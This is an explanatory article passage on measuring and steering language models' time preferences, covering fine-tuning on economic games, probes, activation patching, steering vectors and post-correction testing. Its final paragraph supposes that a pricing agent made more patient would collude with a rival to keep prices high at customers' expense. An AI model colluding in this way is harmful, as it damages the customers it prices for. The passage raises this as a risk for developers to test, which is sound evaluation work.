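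Some encouraging evidence comes from other preferences. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on calculated solutions to economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and another learned to balance its payoff against a moral rule, roughly that it should act as it would want everyone to act. The researchers then had the models set prices in a market with two competing firms, a task that was not in their training.

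The training carried over to pricing decisions. When the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the price that economic theory predicts for competing firms, the moral version charged less, and the original GPT-4o charged somewhat more. A prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion raised all three models' prices. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of the prompt but didn't eliminate it, since the difference in prices between the two prompts was largest for the original model, smaller for the self-interested version and smallest for the moral one. A time preference might behave the same way, though Lu and colleagues trained their models for self-interest and morality, not patience.

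### Finding time preference inside a model

Both methods consider only the text that goes into the model and the choices that come out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues instead examined the activations inside a model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They chose it partly because its prompts have a fixed layout, which makes it possible to compare activations token by token.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the activations from the layer below. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations from one layer. Here, they trained probes to tell short-term options from long-term ones. The best probe used layer 26 and was right 99.2 per cent of the time.

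That figure does not show that the model uses the information, because a probe can find information whether or not the model uses it. In many of the same layers, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also determine how reliable a chain of reasoning had been with over 95 per cent accuracy, although reliability has nothing to do with time.

*Patching* tests whether the model uses the information. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the choice changes. If it does, that component carries something the choice depends on. The attention part of layer 24, which moves information between tokens, had the largest effect. The attention part of layer 21 also ranked high, as did the parts of layers 31 and 35 that process each token separately.

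Four methods, including these two, pointed to layers 17 to 35. That is roughly the upper half of the model, so "located" here refers to a broad region.

The decision takes shape over the few marker tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. Before these tokens, the activations arrange time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries. Over the marker tokens, they separate into two groups, one for the short-term choice and one for the long-term choice. This may help explain why the model can fail the deadline test even though it distinguishes horizons internally. Recognizing that a payment in ten years misses a deadline in five requires the actual dates, and not just a general lean towards "long-term".

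### Steering the activations

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues derived theirs from a probe. Adding it with a positive strength pushes the model towards long-term answers, and a negative strength pushes it towards short-term ones.

The best setting, a strength of 50 at layer 22, raised the score for long-term over short-term completions from 0.17 to 1.39. The score is on a log-odds scale, so the odds rose by a factor of e^1.22, or about 3.4. For a question with exactly the average score, this raises the chance of the long-term completion from 54 to 80 per cent. The same increase would not reverse a strong short-term preference, since a 5 per cent chance of choosing the long-term answer would rise only to about 15 per cent.

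Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate. A developer therefore can't choose the layer for steering by looking for the most accurate probe. Perhaps the preference is easiest to read once it is nearly settled, when steering can do little to change it.

The text deteriorated at a steering strength of 60, so the strength can be raised only slightly above the best setting before quality suffers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of time is curved, so steering far in a straight line moves the activations outside their normal region. As future work, they propose steering methods that follow the curve.

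The vector also changed open-ended answers. At negative strengths the model wrote about what to deal with first, as in an emergency, and at positive strengths it wrote about strategy. A user with a burst pipe needs the first kind of answer, so leaving the vector on for every request would be a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think ordinary post-training may be enough for routine use, and that in high-stakes settings a developer could monitor the activations and intervene only if they drift.

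### Patience in a job search

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tried a similar technique on a task with repeated decisions. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. The worker can accept the offer and earn that wage from then on, or wait for a better one. Each day, the worker has a fixed chance of dying.

Suppose the benefit is $50 a day and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Ignoring the risk of death, a worker with a daily discount factor δ gets 100/(1 − δ) from taking a $100 job now. Holding out for $200 has a value W, where

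W = 50 + δ × (½ × 200/(1 − δ) + ½ × W)

Holding out is better when δ is above 0.5. Cook and colleagues inferred δ from each model's choices. They found the wage at which the model switched from refusing to accepting, then calculated the δ that would make this switching point the best one.

Most of the resulting averages fell between 0.2 and 0.8, which is very impatient. At 0.8 a day, a reward a week away keeps about a fifth of its value. The estimates also depended heavily on the story. When Cook and colleagues replaced the job search with the sale of a financial asset that paid a regular dividend, the estimate for Mistral Small 3.1 fell from about 0.64 to 0.18, while the estimate for Phi 4, a Microsoft model, rose from about 0.20 to 0.58. By contrast, detailed personas explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation in any model's choices.

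To steer the models, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a few words about patience or willingness to take risks. The difference between a model's activations on the two prompts gave them a *control vector* (also called a steering vector). In their published example, steering moved Phi 4 across a wide range of discount factors, up to about 0.85. At that factor, a reward a week away keeps about a third of its value, which is still less patient than the researchers would expect people to be. Gemma 3, a Google model, didn't respond to steering at any strength.

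Gemma 3's resistance was specific to the task. In a game about sharing money, it normally kept everything, but a fairness vector applied at extreme strengths pushed it towards equal splits. Cook and colleagues suspect that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for a single vector to capture.

### When steering patience changes risk

The published example for Phi 4 used the vector for risk rather than the one for patience. Waiting for a better job is risky because the next offer may be worse and the worker may die first. Cook and colleagues' calculation assumes that the worker doesn't mind risk, so a model that became more willing to take risks would appear to have become more patient. They found no clear difference in effectiveness between the risk and patience vectors, so they couldn't tell which preference they had changed.

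Risk and time preferences may also be linked inside the model. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen found a direction in the activations of several models that ordered their choices between lotteries from cautious to bold. Pushing a model towards boldness lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. They report that the link is reversed in people, with more cautious people tending to be more patient. The same push only weakly affected how selfishly the models shared money, and the effect differed between models.

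Some of this could again come from how the model interprets the choice. A model that treats a later payment as uncertain will wait more often once it is less risk-averse, even if its aversion to delay hasn't changed. Either way, a developer who makes a financial assistant more patient may find that it also recommends riskier investments. However, Leng and Nguyen tested how changing a model's risk preference affected its time preference, and the effect may not be the same in reverse.

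Geometry suggests how large the side effect might be. If the directions for time and risk have a cosine similarity of 0.3, a push of 50 along the first also moves the activations by 15 along the second. The developer can subtract that part. With t and u as the time and risk directions, each of length 1, the vector

t − (t · u) u

has no component along u. This removes the overlap at the layer where the developer adds the vector, but later layers may combine the two again, so it doesn't replace a test of the model's choices.

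### What to check afterwards

A developer should run every check on both the original and the corrected model, using the same questions. A placebo also helps, such as a random vector of the same strength, or fine-tuning on the same questions with shuffled answers. If the placebo changes the discount rate as much as the correction does, the correction's effect comes mostly from disturbing the model.

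A model can become more patient without becoming more consistent, so we consider reversals first. Suppose a correction multiplies the odds of waiting by 3.4 on every question. The table shows how likely the model is to wait when offered each of two pairs of payments. The second pair offers a smaller premium for waiting.

| Pair | Sooner payment today | Both payments a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Larger premium, before | 31% | 69% |
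| Larger premium, after | 60% | 88% |
| Smaller premium, before | 12% | 40% |
| Smaller premium, after | 31% | 69% |

Before the correction, the model usually reverses its preference on the first pair and takes the sooner payment both times on the second. Afterwards, it takes the later payment both times on the first pair and reverses its preference on the second. The present bias is just as strong but now appears at different sums. A developer who tested only the first pair would wrongly conclude that the correction had removed it.

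The deadline questions need repeating as well. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 already got about half of them wrong, and a general push towards long-term answers could easily make that worse. So could fine-tuning on examples in which waiting is usually right. Some test questions should therefore include a good reason to take the money now, such as an eviction or a payer close to bankruptcy.

A model whose time preference was corrected by training on choices about money should next be tested on choices about health, study and unpleasant work, including tasks where the unpleasant part comes first and the benefit later. Results can differ even between economic tasks. Personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's choices when it shared money, but about 1 per cent in the job search task.

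A developer should test the correction in several languages, because the training examples or contrasting prompts will probably be in English. GPT-4's patience in 2023 varied several-fold between languages, so the developer should compare the size of the change in each language as well as the final level. If the correction raises the log odds of waiting by 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Russian, it has mostly changed the model's choices in English.

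Answers to single questions are also weak evidence of how a model will behave on long agent tasks, where small chances of giving up at each step add up. Ruling out such small chances takes a lot of testing. Even after 300 independent decisions without a lapse, the failure rate could still be up to about 1 per cent, and at that rate an agent would abandon about 63 per cent of 100-step tasks. The tests should therefore include whole tasks with real opportunities to give up early. They should also place tempting text late in the task, when the developer's instructions are far back in the conversation.

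The developer can check for side effects on risk by testing risk and delay separately, using gambles that pay out immediately and delayed payments that the prompt describes as certain. If only the answers about delay change, the correction probably worked as intended. If the answers about gambles change too, the developer has to decide whether the new attitude to risk is acceptable or try to change time preference without affecting it. Lu and colleagues also used standard tests to check their fine-tuned models for bias, made-up information, needless refusals and resistance to misuse, which is a sensible precaution after any change to the weights.

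Making models more patient can also make them more likely to collude. Suppose two pricing agents each earn 10 a month while both keep prices high. Either could earn 18 for one month by undercutting the other, but both would then compete and earn 4 a month from then on. With a monthly discount factor of δ, keeping prices high is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ), so collusion is more profitable when δ is above about 0.57. An agent with a δ of 0.5 would undercut the other, but if its developer corrected its δ to 0.9, it would keep prices high at customers' expense.
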